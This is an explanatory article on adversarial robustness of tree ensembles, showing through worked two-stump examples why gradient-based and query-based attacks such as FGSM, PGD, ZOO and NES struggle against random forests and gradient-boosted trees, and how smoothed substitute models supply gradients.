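# Why Gradient-Based and Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks Struggle Against Tree Ensembles

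## Tree ensembles, their box-shaped regions and the attacker's task

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of comparisons. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as a loan applicant's income and age or the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each internal node of the tree compares one feature with a fixed value, the threshold. If the feature is at or below the threshold, the input goes to the left branch; otherwise, it goes right. The path ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output, either a class label or a number. The smallest tree, with one internal node and two leaves, is called a decision stump.

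Training picks the features and thresholds greedily. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical procedure. Starting at the root, the algorithm searches for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes by a measure such as information gain or Gini impurity. It then splits the training data there and repeats the search on each side.

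A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees to get a score. With two classes, a score above zero means the positive label and any other score the negative one. A random forest, one of the two common kinds, trains each tree separately on a random sample of the data, with random subsets of the features, and then averages the trees or lets them vote. The other kind, gradient-boosted decision trees (GBDT), builds its trees one after another. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, write such a model as a sum f1(x) + … + fK(x), in which each term is the number at the leaf that x reaches in one of the K trees. At every round, the training algorithm adds the tree that most reduces the remaining loss and shrinks the new tree's leaf values by a constant factor to leave room for later trees. The "gradient" in the name is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's current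 output, used during training. It is not taken with respect to the features of an input, so it doesn't directly help an attacker. Random forests go back to Tin Kam Ho (1995) and Leo Breiman (2001), and gradient boosting to Jerome Friedman (2001), as cited in *GPU-acceleration for Large-scale Tree Boosting* (2017).

Both kinds do well on tabular data, the form that most financial and security records take. Chen and Guestrin counted 17 users of their XGBoost software among 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015, and malware classification was one of the tasks. Chen and colleagues name fraud and malware detection as critical applications that already use large tree-boosting systems. Attackers profit when such systems give wrong answers, and some attackers need many wrong answers. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos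 and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scammers who have to register many internet domain names, when some registries use learned models to flag new registrations as likely phishing sites or fake shops.

### Adversarial examples and minimal distortion

An adversarial example differs only slightly from an input the model classifies correctly, yet the model gives it a different label. Cascioli and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank that uses a model to decide on loans. Adding one month to an applicant's work seniority changes the decision. The original record is the victim example, written x0, and the altered record is the adversarial example.

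The size of the difference depends on the norm, the rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. Suppose the attacker changes one feature by 3, another by 4, and leaves the rest unchanged.

- The ℓ1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 16, and gives 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest change and gives 4.

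A fourth measure, ℓ0, counts the changed features, here 2. The choice of measure affects the optimal attack. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, observe that ℓ0 favours a few changes of any size and ℓ1 a few changes of limited size, whereas ℓ2 leads to small changes over more features and ℓ∞ to the smallest possible change spread evenly over all of them. None of these measures necessarily reflects how hard a change is for the attacker to make. A spammer may find one feature easy to alter and another impossible, and some features depend on each other, as when exactly one of several yes-or-no columns must be "yes". Kantchelian and colleagues can add such constraints to their exact method, but most papers leave them out and measure only distance in feature space.

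The distance from the victim example to an adversarial example is the distortion, and the smallest distortion that changes the label is the minimal distortion, r*:

r* = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x0 + δ) ≠ f(x0),

where f gives the label and δ is the list of changes. It is a property of the model and the victim example. No attack enters into the definition. An attack that succeeds has found some δ that works, so its distortion is an upper bound on r*, and nothing in the attack's output shows how far above r* it lies. Verification methods work from below: they prove that no adversarial example exists within some radius. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, put both next to the exact value for a GBDT of four trees trained on breast-cancer data, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. The average ℓ∞ distortion that a decision-based attack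 reached was 0.221. The exact average r* was 0.210, and their verification method guaranteed 0.208. Exact values are a luxury, since finding r* is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general.

Tree ensembles can have a small r*, even though their outputs change in coarse, abrupt steps and lack the smooth slopes that make neural networks easy to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell a handwritten 2 from a handwritten 6, including a boosted model of 1,000 trees with a test error of 0.25% and a random forest of 80 trees with an error of 0.20%. They took 100 test images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest label-changing distortion in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The two tree ensembles were the least robust under all four measures. For two of the other models, a neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers used best-effort attacks,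 which can overstate robustness. But the trees were also less robust than the linear models and a piecewise-linear one, for which the optimum was exact. The test covers only one pair of digits, but it is enough to show that an accurate tree ensemble can still have adversarial examples very close to its inputs.

### Three levels of access

The attacker's task depends on what the attacker can see as well as where the adversarial examples lie. A white-box attacker sees the whole model, including every feature, threshold and leaf value. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the score, or a probability computed from it. A decision-based attacker sees only the final label for each input. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) calls the last two settings soft-label and hard-label black-box access, and both pairs of names are in common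 use.

A query is one input submitted to the model, together with the answer received. For a two-class model, a decision-based query reveals only whether the label has changed, which is a single bit. Queries cost money or take time, and a long run of near-identical ones may attract attention, so researchers studying black-box attacks usually count them.

Researchers often object that white-box access is unrealistic for an outsider, as Chen and colleagues note in their paper on robust trees. The objection is weaker when the "attacker" is the model's owner trying to measure r*, because the owner already has the thresholds.

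### A leaf is a box

The thresholds on the path to a leaf limit which inputs can reach it. For example, a path might require that feature 1 is at most 10, feature 2 is above 3, and feature 1 is at most 6. An input reaches this leaf exactly when its first feature is at most 6 and its second is above 3. The threshold of 10 has no effect on the final region because the later threshold of 6 is tighter. All other features can take any value.

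Chen and colleagues, in the verification paper, turn this into a procedure that covers a whole tree in one pass. Every node gets a box, which is one interval (l, r] per feature, meaning all values above l up to and including r. The root's box is the entire input space, with every interval running from −∞ to +∞. A node that splits feature t at threshold η passes its box to both children with a single alteration:

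- for the left child, the upper end of interval t becomes the smaller of r and η;
- for the right child, the lower end of interval t becomes the larger of l and η.

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, called a leaf box. Every input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so the tree's leaf boxes never overlap and together fill the input space.

The intervals are open below and closed above because an input exactly on a threshold goes left. Some descriptions of tree software use the opposite convention and send it right. The choice only affects which of two neighbouring boxes contains their shared edge.

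Most leaf boxes are very large. In a tree of depth 8, the path to a leaf can restrict at most eight features, so on 784-pixel images each leaf box is unbounded along at least 776 feature axes. The model's fine structure comes from overlaying the partitions of hundreds of such trees.

### Cells and leaf tuples

An input x reaches one leaf in each of the K trees. The list of these leaves is its leaf tuple. The inputs that share a tuple form a cell, which is the intersection of the K leaf boxes and is therefore also a box. Computing the cell takes only comparisons, because for each feature its lower end is the largest of the K lower ends and its upper end is the smallest of the K upper ends.

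The score is the sum of the K leaf values, and none of the leaves changes within a cell, so the score and the label are constant there. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat all the inputs in a cell as a single object and search over tuples for an adversarial example. The same description covers random forests, since a majority vote is the sign of a sum in which each tree contributes +1 or −1. With more than two classes, each class has its own group of trees, and the model predicts the class whose group has the largest score. Chen and colleagues reduce that case to two classes by taking the trees of the correct class and of one other class and reversing the sign of one group's leaf values.

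With 100 trees of 256 leaves each, there are 256^100 possible tuples, more than 10^240. Most of them may correspond to no input. Suppose one tree splits feature 1 at 3 and another splits it at 5. Together they have four tuples, but feature 1 can't be both at most 3 and above 5, so only three tuples have a non-empty cell. Tuples with a non-empty cell are called valid.

The thresholds give a rough upper bound on the number of cells that remain. If feature j has m_j distinct thresholds, the thresholds divide the space into a grid of (m_1 + 1) × … × (m_d + 1) compartments. All cell edges lie on thresholds, so there cannot be more cells than compartments. The 100 trees above contain at most 25,500 thresholds. With only two input features, that would allow at most about 163 million cells, which a computer can enumerate. With 784 features, the bound is again far too large to enumerate.

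### Valid exactly when the boxes meet in pairs

Checking whether a tuple is valid only requires looking at its K boxes two at a time. In the verification paper, Chen and colleagues prove that if every pair among K boxes has a point in common, then all K boxes have a point in common. The converse is obvious, so a tuple is valid if and only if its leaf boxes intersect pairwise.

The proof starts with a single feature, where the boxes are intervals (l_1, r_1], …, (l_K, r_K]. Two intervals overlap only if each one's lower end is below the other's upper end. If every pair overlaps, then every lower end is below every upper end, so the largest lower end is below the smallest upper end, and the values between those two lie in all K intervals. If the boxes have d features and every pair of boxes overlaps, then their intervals overlap in every feature. By the same argument, each feature has values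 that lie in all K of its intervals, and an input with one such value per feature lies in all K boxes.

This depends on the shapes being boxes with parallel sides. The three sides of a triangle, for example, meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three.

By the theorem, the ensemble can be represented as a graph. Each leaf of each tree is a vertex, and two leaves are connected when their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree are never connected, so a clique of K leaves, a set in which every leaf is connected to every other, contains one leaf per tree and is a valid tuple by the theorem. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same construction and identifies each of these largest cliques with one output configuration of the ensemble. Chen and colleagues introduced the theorem for verification, which checks whether any clique near the victim example has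 a score of the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues use it in an attack to quickly test which leaves of one tree can replace the current leaf while the leaves of all the other trees stay the same.

### The distance from a point to a cell

An attacker also needs to know how far the victim is from a cell with the wrong label, which is easy to compute when the cell is a box. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, state the rule for all the norms above. Each feature value that already lies in the cell's interval stays the same, a value below the interval is raised to the lower end, and a value above it is reduced to the upper end. The result is the point in the cell nearest to the victim, and the norm of the difference between the two is the distance. This calculation takes time proportional to the number of features.

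Suppose the victim example is (0, 6, 4), and the cell covers values above 3 and up to 5 for the first feature, at most 2 for the second, and above 1 for the third. The first feature has to rise by 3, the second has to fall by 4, and the third can stay the same, so the distance is 7 under the ℓ1 norm, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ∞.

For the first feature, the cell contains only values above 3, so the attacker has to go slightly past 3. For the second, reaching 2 is enough, because the interval includes it. In general, a value moving down changes branch when it reaches the threshold, while a value moving up has to pass it. The distance to a cell can therefore be an infimum, a value that one can approach as closely as one likes without reaching it. Wang and colleagues' rule treats the box as if it included its edges, which still gives the correct distance. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver has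 to return an actual input, so they step over the edge by a guard value of 0.0001.

Under this rule, the minimal distortion r* is the distance from x0 to the nearest valid cell with the wrong label. For a single tree, one can compute the distance to every leaf box with the wrong label and keep the smallest. For an ensemble, each distance is just as easy to compute, and the only difficulty is the number of cells.

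### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. In a tree ensemble it can only run along the sides of cells, and each side lies in a plane where one feature equals one threshold. The boundary therefore consists of flat faces, each perpendicular to one coordinate axis, that meet at right angles. Where the true border between two classes is slanted or curved, the ensemble approximates it with a staircase. Trees that compare weighted combinations of features would allow slanted faces, but Kantchelian and colleagues set these "oblique" trees aside because ensembles rarely use them, partly due to the computation needed to train them.

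A node deep in a tree only affects the inputs that reach it, so its threshold forms a face in only part of the input space. Even where crossing a threshold changes a leaf, the score may move from one positive value to another, leaving the label unchanged. One step can also change leaves in several trees at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that ensembles often contain the same threshold many times, for instance when the features were originally whole-number pixel values, and an input that crosses such a threshold changes leaves in every tree that uses it in that part of the space.

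When an input crosses a face, the score jumps by a fixed amount, the difference between the new leaf values and the old. A continuous score that changes sign between two points must pass through zero, and the points where it is zero make up the boundary. But a tree ensemble's score takes only finitely many values, and zero need not be one of them. In XGBoost, the best value for a leaf is −G/(H + λ), where G and H are sums of first and second derivatives of the loss over the training examples in that leaf and λ is a constant that keeps the values small. There is no particular reason for a sum of hundreds of such fractions to be exactly zero. A random forest with an even number of voting trees can produce a tie, but then the score is zero throughout a whole cell rather than on a surface. So an attacker generally has no zero level to search for, and the boundary is not the smooth surface that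 several decision-based attacks assume.

### A two-stump example

Two stumps are enough to show all of this in the plane. Write x1 and x2 for the two features of an input.

- Stump 1 gives +2 if x1 is above 4, and −1 otherwise.
- Stump 2 gives +2 if x2 is above 7, and −1 otherwise.

The score is the sum of the two outputs, and the label is its sign. The victim example is (0, 0), where both stumps output −1. Each stump has two leaves, so there are four tuples. All four are valid because the stumps split on different features, so each leaf box of one stump overlaps both leaf boxes of the other.

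| Cell | Leaf values | Score | Label | ℓ1 distance from (0, 0) | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 7 | −1, −1 | −2 | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 > 4, x2 ≤ 7 | +2, −1 | +1 | positive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 7 | −1, +2 | +1 | positive | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| x1 > 4, x2 > 7 | +2, +2 | +4 | positive | 11 | √65 ≈ 8.06 | 7 |

The two thresholds cut the plane with a vertical line at x1 = 4 and a horizontal line at x2 = 7. Only half of each line belongs to the decision boundary. The vertical line separates −2 from +1 where x2 is at most 7. Above that, it separates +1 from +4, which leaves the label unchanged. The horizontal line likewise matters only where x1 is at most 4. The boundary is therefore a right angle with its corner at (4, 7), and the negative region is everything below and to the left of it. A score-based attacker could detect the other two half-lines,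 but a decision-based attacker could not. The score jumps from −2 to +1 at the boundary, and no input has a score of zero.

The nearest cell with the wrong label is the one to the right, at distance 4. The point (4, 0) lies on the threshold but still goes left in stump 1 and still scores −2. The points (4.1, 0) and (4.001, 0) are adversarial, with distortions 4.1 and 4.001. There is always a closer adversarial example, so no input attains the minimal ℓ2 distortion of 4. With Kantchelian and colleagues' guard value, the answer would be 4.0001.

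The top-right cell shows why the choice of norm affects more than the final number. Suppose the attacker may move the victim example by at most 7.5. In ℓ∞, the permitted inputs form a square around (0, 0) with axis-parallel sides. This square is itself a box, so the pairwise theorem applies to it. It overlaps the regions x1 > 4 and x2 > 7, so it must also overlap the cell where both conditions hold, and the point (4.1, 7.1) is within reach. In ℓ2, the permitted inputs form a disc. The disc also overlaps both regions, which are 4 and 7 away, but it misses the cell where they cross, which is 8.06 away. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the features share the perturbation budget. Under ℓ∞, each feature can change by the full 7.5 regardless of the others, while under ℓ1 or ℓ2, changing x1 reduces how much x2 can change.

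## Why a tree ensemble gives no usable gradient

A table of four cells is enough to find the nearest adversarial example for two stumps. A neural network has no such table, so attackers usually follow its gradient. The gradient has one slope per feature, which is the rate at which an output of the model changes as that feature rises and the others stay the same. An attacker with white-box access computes all the slopes at once by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.

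### How three common attacks use the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x = x0 + ε · sign(∇J(x0)).

J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and ε is the most that any one feature may change. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Near x0 the loss is roughly linear, and for a linear loss the most damaging change under an ℓ∞ limit moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The small effects add up, so in a linear model with n features and an average absolute weight of m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this one step with ε = 0.25 to images of handwritten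 digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, and a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇J(x(t))) ).

After each step, the projection Π moves the input back to the nearest point within the permitted distance of x0. Attackers often begin from a random point in that region and run the attack several times. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

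Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for a small distortion directly instead of fixing a limit beforehand. It minimises

‖x − x0‖² + c · L(x),

where L(x) is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The first term keeps the input close to the victim example and the second pushes it towards a wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attacker searches for a good value. A standard optimiser then follows the gradient of the whole sum downhill.

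### Flat inside a cell, undefined on its faces

A tree ensemble's score is constant inside a cell, so changing one feature by a nonzero amount h too small to leave the cell changes the score by 0. The partial derivative for that feature is the limit of 0/h as h approaches 0, which is 0. This holds for every feature, so the gradient is zero everywhere inside the cell.

Choosing a different loss doesn't help. The loss depends on the features only through the scores, so by the chain rule its slope is some number times zero. Turning the scores into probabilities first adds another factor, but the product is still zero.

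On a face of the cell, the derivative usually doesn't exist. In the two-stump example, the point (4, 0) lies on a face and still scores −2. Lowering x1 doesn't change the score, so the slope on that side is 0. Raising x1 by h lifts the score by 3, so the slope is 3/h. That is 300 for h = 0.01 and 30,000 for h = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as h shrinks. Faces have no thickness, so an attack would rarely land on one by chance.

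With a zero gradient, the three attacks behave as follows.

- FGSM adds ε · sign(0), which is 0, and returns the victim example unchanged.
- PGD stays wherever it starts. If it starts from a random point, its result is that random point, so twenty restarts amount to twenty random guesses.
- In Carlini and Wagner's attack, c · L(x) has zero slope for every value of c. Only the distance term has a slope, and it pulls the input towards x0. An attacker who starts at the misclassified point (6, 6) slides down the diagonal, crosses back into the negative cell at (4, 4) and continues to (0, 0).

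White-box access doesn't make the gradient any more useful. To fool the two-stump model from (0, 0), an attacker needs to know that the first stump's output rises by 3 once x1 passes 4. Both numbers are in the model file, but neither can be recovered from the gradient at (0, 0), which would be the same if the threshold were 400. The gradient depends only on how the model behaves arbitrarily close to the input, and no threshold is that close to (0, 0).

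*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) concludes that no existing gradient-based method can attack a GBDT, even in the white-box setting, because the gradient doesn't exist. Strictly speaking, the gradient exists almost everywhere and is zero. An attack therefore runs to the end and reports that it found nothing, instead of stopping with an error as it would if the derivative were missing.

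### Estimating slopes from scores

A score-based attacker can't run backpropagation on any model and has to estimate slopes from the answers to queries. *ZOO* (2017), named after "zeroth order optimization", does this one feature at a time with a finite difference. For feature i, it queries the model twice and computes

slope_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h,

where f is the quantity to differentiate and e_i stands for a change of 1 in feature i alone. The attack then minimises a version of Carlini and Wagner's sum that uses only the model's output probabilities. On neural networks this loses very little. For untargeted attacks on handwritten digits, where any wrong label counts, *ZOO* reports 100% success with an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box original.

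The estimate compares scores a distance h on either side of a point, so unlike the true derivative, it can be affected by a nearby threshold. In the two-stump example with h = 0.01, the estimated slope of the score along x1 at (0, 0) is 0, because the scores at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are both −2. At (3.995, 0), the two queries fall on either side of the threshold and return +1 and −2, so the estimate is 3/0.02 = 150.

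These two values are typical of step functions. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and the score jumps by J at a single threshold. The estimate is J/(2h) if the input lies within h of the threshold, and 0 otherwise. For an input at a random position, the first case has a probability of about 2h, so the average estimate is J, the score's overall rise across the range. But the mean square of the estimate is J²/(2h), which doubles each time the attacker halves h. On a smooth function, the error shrinks in proportion to h², so a smaller step is better until rounding errors take over.

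*ZOO* uses h = 0.0001 in all its experiments, on features scaled to a range of about 1. With that step, one position in 5,000 gives an estimate of 5,000·J and the other 4,999 give zero. A large ensemble has many thresholds, which makes a non-zero estimate somewhat more likely. For the earlier ensemble of 100 trees, which has at most 25,500 thresholds, estimating every slope once on a 784-pixel image takes 1,568 queries. If the thresholds are spread evenly, at most about five of the 784 estimates will be non-zero on average, and probably fewer, since most thresholds affect only part of the input space.

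ZOO can do worse on real images than at random positions. When a pixel's 256 grey levels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.0039 apart. If the ensemble's thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring levels, every pixel of an unaltered image is almost 0.002 from the nearest threshold. That is about twenty times ZOO's step, so all 784 gradient estimates are exactly zero.

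Zero slope estimates harm the attack more than very large ones. ZOO's preferred optimiser, ADAM, divides each feature's slope estimate by a running measure of its recent size, so the first non-zero estimate moves the feature by about the chosen step size, whether the estimate is 15 or 15,000. A zero estimate stays zero after rescaling, so it gives no direction. In the experiments on small images, the attack updates 128 features per iteration and stops early once the loss has failed to fall for 100 iterations, so on a completely flat region it would use 25,600 queries before stopping.

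The convergence theory behind such methods doesn't help either. As *ZOO* notes, the proofs assume a smooth function and show convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. On a tree ensemble, every input inside a cell is already a stationary point, including the victim example.

### What a larger step gains and loses

Increasing h can produce a nonzero slope, but too large an h hides which threshold is closer. At (0, 0) in the example, h = 5 gives a slope of 3/10 = 0.3 along x1 and 0 along x2, which points to the nearest adversarial cell, past x1 = 4. With h = 8, the steps cross both thresholds, and both slopes are 3/16 = 0.1875, even though the x1 threshold is at 4 and the x2 threshold is at 7.

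Large steps can also skip over an adversarial cell. If the score rises by 3 at x1 = 4 and falls by 3 at x1 = 6, a query at x1 = 8 returns the original score, so the estimated slope is zero even though the cell between 4 and 6 is adversarial.

The finite difference (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/2h is the exact derivative of a blurred model, whose score at each point is the average of f over an interval that extends h to either side along one feature. An attacker who uses finite differences therefore follows the gradient of the blurred model, and h sets the amount of blur. If h is very small, the blurred model is still flat almost everywhere, and if h is large, nearby thresholds merge. A good h is comparable to the distance to the thresholds that matter, but that distance varies between inputs and a black-box attacker doesn't know it.

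Software can hide this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library of attacks and defences for many kinds of model, including those built with XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn. The library's white-box attacks require a model class with functions that return gradients, while its black-box attacks require only the basic class, whose main function returns predictions. The paper lists ZOO among the attacks that don't access gradients, so a user can run it on a random forest or any other tree ensemble. But the predictions for two inputs 0.0002 apart may be identical, so whether the attack makes progress depends on the step size h that the user sets.

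*ZOO* says its method can in principle attack other classifiers with the same kind of output, but its experiments cover only neural networks. They show how well finite differences work on smooth models, but not on trees.

### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient with natural evolution strategies (NES). This method adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to all the features at once and estimates the gradient of the average score over that noise. PGD then uses the estimate in place of the exact gradient.

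This average is smooth even when the score is a step function. For a tree ensemble, it is a weighted sum over cells: the score of each cell times the probability that the noisy input lands in it. The scores are fixed numbers. As x moves, the bell curve moves with it, and the probabilities change gradually. Differentiating the average therefore means differentiating the probabilities, and the model's own derivative never enters the calculation. For n pairs of queries, the estimate is

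(1/2nσ) · Σ ( s(x + σu) − s(x − σu) ) · u,

where s is the score, σ is the width of the noise, and u is a fresh list of random numbers for each pair. Using each u with both signs reduces the random error.

In the two-stump example, the exact slope of the average along x1 is (3/σ)·φ((4 − x1)/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The same formula with 7 in place of 4 gives the slope along x2. At (0, 0), the values are:

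| Noise width σ | Slope along x1 | Slope along x2 | Chance that one query passes x1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | almost 0 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0013 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.065 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 31% |

None of the slopes is exactly zero, because a bell curve always puts some weight on the far side of a threshold. At σ = 2, the slope along x1 is about 60 times the slope along x2, which clearly and correctly indicates that the nearer threshold is in the first feature. At σ = 8, the ratio is only 1.3.

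The attacker, however, has to estimate these slopes from a limited number of queries. With σ = 1, only about one query in 30,000 passes x1 = 4, so a batch of 50 almost always returns identical scores and an estimate of exactly zero. With σ = 2, this still happens in about 31% of batches. Ilyas and colleagues used a width of 0.001 for neural networks, on images where each pixel could change by up to 0.05. That width would fail on a tree ensemble whose thresholds are all much more than a few thousandths away from the input, for the same reason that ZOO's small h fails.

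Gaussian sampling has an advantage over finite differences when there are many features. A ZOO query changes one feature and can only cross thresholds in that feature, while a noisy query changes all of them. If 100 features each have a 2.3% chance of crossing an important threshold, about 90% of noisy queries will cross at least one. Fifty noisy queries can then give some information about the whole gradient, whereas finite differences need two queries for every feature.

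But a noisy query doesn't show which feature caused the jump. Suppose one of 25 pairs with σ = 2 crosses x1 = 4, with u = (2.3, −1). The formula multiplies the jump of 3 by both entries, giving 0.069 along x1 and −0.03 along x2. The value for x1 is close to the true 0.081. The value for x2 is due purely to chance, has the wrong sign and is more than 20 times the true slope in magnitude. PGD makes this worse because it keeps only the signs, so it moves x2 as far as x1. Averaging over more pairs reduces the error but requires more queries.

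*NATTACK* (2019) reports that the performance of NES varies even between neural networks and suggests that its gradient estimates are unstable on less smooth networks. Tree ensembles are an extreme case of non-smooth models.

### How far "gradient methods do not apply" is true

A tree ensemble never gives a usable exact gradient, because FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack all get zeros. Estimated gradients fail in the same way if the step or noise used to estimate them is much smaller than the distance to the nearest relevant threshold. With larger steps or noise, the attacker gets a noisy but useful direction.

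When a neural network returns only a label, its output is also a step function of the input. Cheng and colleagues point out that finite differences fail on it because small changes to the input leave the label the same. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by measuring how often the target label survived random changes to the image and estimating the gradient of that average. The attack gave 90% of the images a label chosen in advance, but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. With probabilities available, 99.2% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 11,550 queries. So averaging can make a step function usable, though in this case it took more than 200 times as many queries. The score of a tree ensemble should be easier to work with than a bare label, since it can change at many thresholds where the label stays the same.

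Results on a random forest also show that NES's estimates were not all zero, because the attack lowered accuracy far more than random changes did. In a comparison with attacks on smoothed trees, *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (Castiglione, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports that NES cut the forest's accuracy on salary data from 77.6% to 7.2%, while uniformly random changes within the same limits cut it only to 43.7%.

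Castiglione and colleagues also mention that the width is harder to choose when features aren't rescaled, which is often the case with trees because they only compare values with thresholds. A noise width of 2 may span several thresholds for an age in years and none for an income in dollars. The attacker then needs a separate width for each feature, or at least some idea of each feature's range.

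### Why a failed gradient attack is not evidence of robustness

Researchers have already mistaken useless gradients for robustness in neural networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or too extreme to use. Attacks adapted to these problems broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially, by finding adversarial examples that the original evaluations had missed.

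"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses "gradient masking" for any case where a model lacks useful gradients for an attacker, and "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes this. One form is "shattered gradients", which are non-existent or incorrect, for instance because the defence includes an operation with no derivative. Tree ensembles also lack useful gradients, but they are not a defence and their thresholds are not chosen to hide anything, so "obfuscated" describes them poorly. A failed attack on them can still be mistaken for evidence of robustness, as it can with these defences.

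The paper lists warning signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient and not because the model is robust. Several of them appear when someone runs PGD from the victim example on a tree ensemble:

- Raising the distortion limit doesn't raise the success rate. PGD stays at x0 whatever the limit is.
- An attack with no limit at all fails to reach 100% success, although some input with another label nearly always exists.
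- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses, as the random changes in the salary test did.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. Cheng and colleagues found adversarial examples for a GBDT within 30,000 queries, using only its labels.

Chen and colleagues warn that people may think tree models are more robust than neural networks because they are not smooth, but their experiments show that small changes easily fool tree models too. Against the two tree ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues tested, FGSM would have returned every digit image unchanged, although both ensembles were less robust than the linear models in the same test. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

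One remedy for shattered gradients is to run the real model forwards but, when computing the gradient backwards, replace the part that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. In the simplest case, the defence cleans up an image before classification. The output of this step is nearly equal to its input, so the attacker can treat its slope as 1. This doesn't work for a tree, because a leaf value doesn't resemble the features that led to it. The attacker has to find a smooth function that behaves like the trees themselves.

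## Smoothed and substitute models as a source of gradients

An attacker with white-box access can build a smooth version of the ensemble by keeping its thresholds and leaf values and softening every split. Without that access, the attacker can query the ensemble, train a neural network or another differentiable model on its outputs, and attack that model. Both methods use the gradient of an approximation, so the attacker still has to test every result on the original ensemble.

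### Turning each split into a sigmoid

Castiglione and colleagues soften the splits. They use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

At a node that splits feature j at threshold η, a real tree sends the whole input one way. The smoothed tree sends a share

q = sigmoid( (x_j − η) / (τ · s_j) )

to the right and the remaining 1 − q to the left. Here s_j is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, which puts all features on a common scale, and τ is a setting called the temperature. An input exactly on the threshold splits half and half. As τ approaches 0, the shares approach 0 and 1, and the smoothed tree turns back into the original.

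A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path. The smoothed tree multiplies each leaf's value by its weight and outputs the sum, and the smoothed ensemble adds up its trees' outputs as before.

The earlier path requires feature 1 to be at most 10, feature 2 to be above 3, and feature 1 to be at most 6, so the input (5, 4) reaches its leaf. If τ and both standard deviations are 1, the three shares are 0.993, 0.731 and 0.731, and the leaf's weight is 0.53. The other 47% goes to leaves that the input does not reach in the real tree. The threshold of 10 now lowers the weight slightly, although it had no effect on the leaf box. Deeper trees spread their weight further. If an input passes eight comparisons by one unit each, its own leaf gets a weight of only 0.08.

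Soft decision trees, which Ozan İrsoy, Olcay Taner Yıldız and Ethem Alpaydın described in 2012, are trained with similar gradual splits, so FGSM or PGD can use the gradient of a deployed soft tree directly. Castiglione and colleagues instead smooth an ordinary ensemble after training, and only for the attack. The deployed model keeps its hard splits, so it differs from the smoothed model that supplies the gradient.

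### The temperature dilemma

The two-stump example shows how the temperature controls this gap. With a standard deviation of 1, the smoothed stump 1 is

−1 + 3 · sigmoid( (x1 − 4) / τ ),

and its slope is (3/τ) · q(1 − q). The table gives this slope at x1 = 0, and the point at which the label of the whole smoothed model changes as x1 rises and x2 stays at 0. In the real model, the change comes at x1 = 4.

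| Temperature τ | Slope at x1 = 0 | Smoothed label changes at x1 = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000014 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 4.30 |
| 8 | 0.088 | −0.17 |

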